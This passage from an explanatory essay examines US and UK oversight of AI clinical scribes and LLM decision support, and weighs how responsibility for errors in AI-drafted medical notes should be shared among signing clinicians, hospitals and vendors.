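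An FDA official said at a March 2026 town hall that LLMs can qualify in the same way (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)). Asked what usability evidence would show that clinicians can review the advice adequately, the official said the FDA has no specific recommendations but may request such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies. A developer may therefore satisfy the criterion by making review possible, without showing that clinicians do it well. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could read the passages behind each answer but still replaced some of their own correct answers with wrong ones.

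US oversight of scribes is looser still. Ratwani, who studies how people interact with health technology, says in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) that there is no federal safeguard to vet them. The federal health IT office has also proposed rules that would drop a requirement for user-centered design tests, in which developers of health record software try their products on doctors and nurses. These tests are one of the few times a developer might discover that reviewers overlook errors.

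The second version of NHS England's guidance, which Ashfords' *AI‑enabled ambient scribing in the NHS* (2026) dates to March 2026, places the most demands on institutions. Under it, institutions should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, train users to review and revise drafts, and treat automation bias as a risk to reduce. They should also audit documentation continually and collect their own monitoring data instead of depending on the manufacturer's. The guidance does not specify an audit comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note, which would show how well review works.

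NHS England also keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Its separate advice, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, tells clinicians to check that their organization has approved a product. That is more realistic than expecting clinicians to investigate the product themselves. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of scribes available in the UK in November 2025, reports that clinicians who want to verify a scribe's regulatory status lack support.

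### Should the signer answer for the record?

The argument for holding the signer responsible rests on what the signer knows about the patient. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (2026), Bala, a health care revenue analyst, argues that a proofreader can check whether words are correct, but only a physician can check whether they are true. A doctor who examined a patient's knee, for example, can compare the draft with what the examination showed, which the vendor's engineers cannot do. The doctor can also phone the patient or discard the draft.

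A practical argument for holding clinicians responsible is that a patient with a wrong diagnosis in their record needs one identifiable person who has to correct it. If clinicians could blame the software, they would have less reason to read the draft, and the patient might have to work out which of several companies was at fault. Clinicians have also always been responsible for their notes, including those they wrote in a hurry.

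Critics reply that knowing the patient is not enough. Medical Xpress (2024) warns that busy clinicians may simply accept an AI scribe's summaries, and that tired or inexperienced ones may assume the AI is right and their own memory is wrong. Clinicians also may not know which parts of a draft to check. Geetter, a lawyer quoted by Healthcare Dive, points out that a human scribe can ask about something unclear, while an AI scribe picks one interpretation without flagging it.

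Signers also control few of the conditions that determine whether they can catch an error. The employer may choose the product, set the number of appointments and decide whether to keep the recording. The FDA accepts that a clinician without enough time can't independently review software's advice, though it applies this only to urgent decisions. A doctor with a full inbox may have just as little time for each draft, even when nothing in it is an emergency.

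This is a good reason to give hospitals and vendors duties of their own, but a weak reason to release the signer from responsibility altogether. It is fair to expect a doctor who has just decided to stop tacrolimus to notice a note that reads "Continue tacrolimus," but less fair to blame a doctor for forgetting one allergy, mentioned hours earlier, that the scribe left out. And if a scribe omits diagnoses from many of its notes, as one did in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the vendor or hospital could find the fault by checking a sample, whereas leaving it to the signers means that hundreds of doctors must each notice the same gap every day.

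### Ways to share the work and the blame

People on both sides of this dispute support some of the same measures. The experts interviewed by Healthcare Dive want hospitals to run pilots and approve scribes centrally, so that doctors don't have to judge products alone. Ontario's experience suggests that central approval helps only if products can be rejected for inaccuracy. A hospital could, for example, reject any scribe that records the wrong drug in a test visit, even if it scores well on price or ease of use.

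Hospitals also need to monitor errors after the pilot, because a scribe's accuracy can change. Abridge says it tracks clinicians' edits, ratings and comments, according to HealthDay. Bala suggests that clinics track how many notes go out unedited. Either method could reveal a sudden change, but auditing notes against recordings would be more informative, because editing is a poor measure of caught errors.

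Bala also proposes protecting the time that scribes save, so that clinics don't fill it with extra visits. Checking 20 notes a day for one minute each would take 20 minutes, slightly more than the 16 minutes of documentation that scribes saved in the five-center study, so this much checking might use up the whole saving. Reviewing each note soon after the visit could make the checks more effective. Healthcare Dive's experts also suggest EHR prompts to confirm drugs, doses and allergies, where a missed error is especially likely to matter.

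Contracts could divide the cost of the errors that remain. A vendor might pay for harm from a fault that recurs across its notes, and a hospital might pay if it knew about a fault and kept using the tool. The clinician who signed the note would still be responsible for false statements that a careful reader who was at the visit should have recognized. NHS England advises trusts to set out such responsibilities clearly, including for any templates they customize.

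Dividing the blame requires evidence of who made the mistake. If the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can show whether the scribe misheard "right knee" or the doctor said "left". Keeping recordings would help settle such disputes and make audits possible. But it means storing patients' private conversations for longer, and the Ohio lawsuit shows that some patients object to that.
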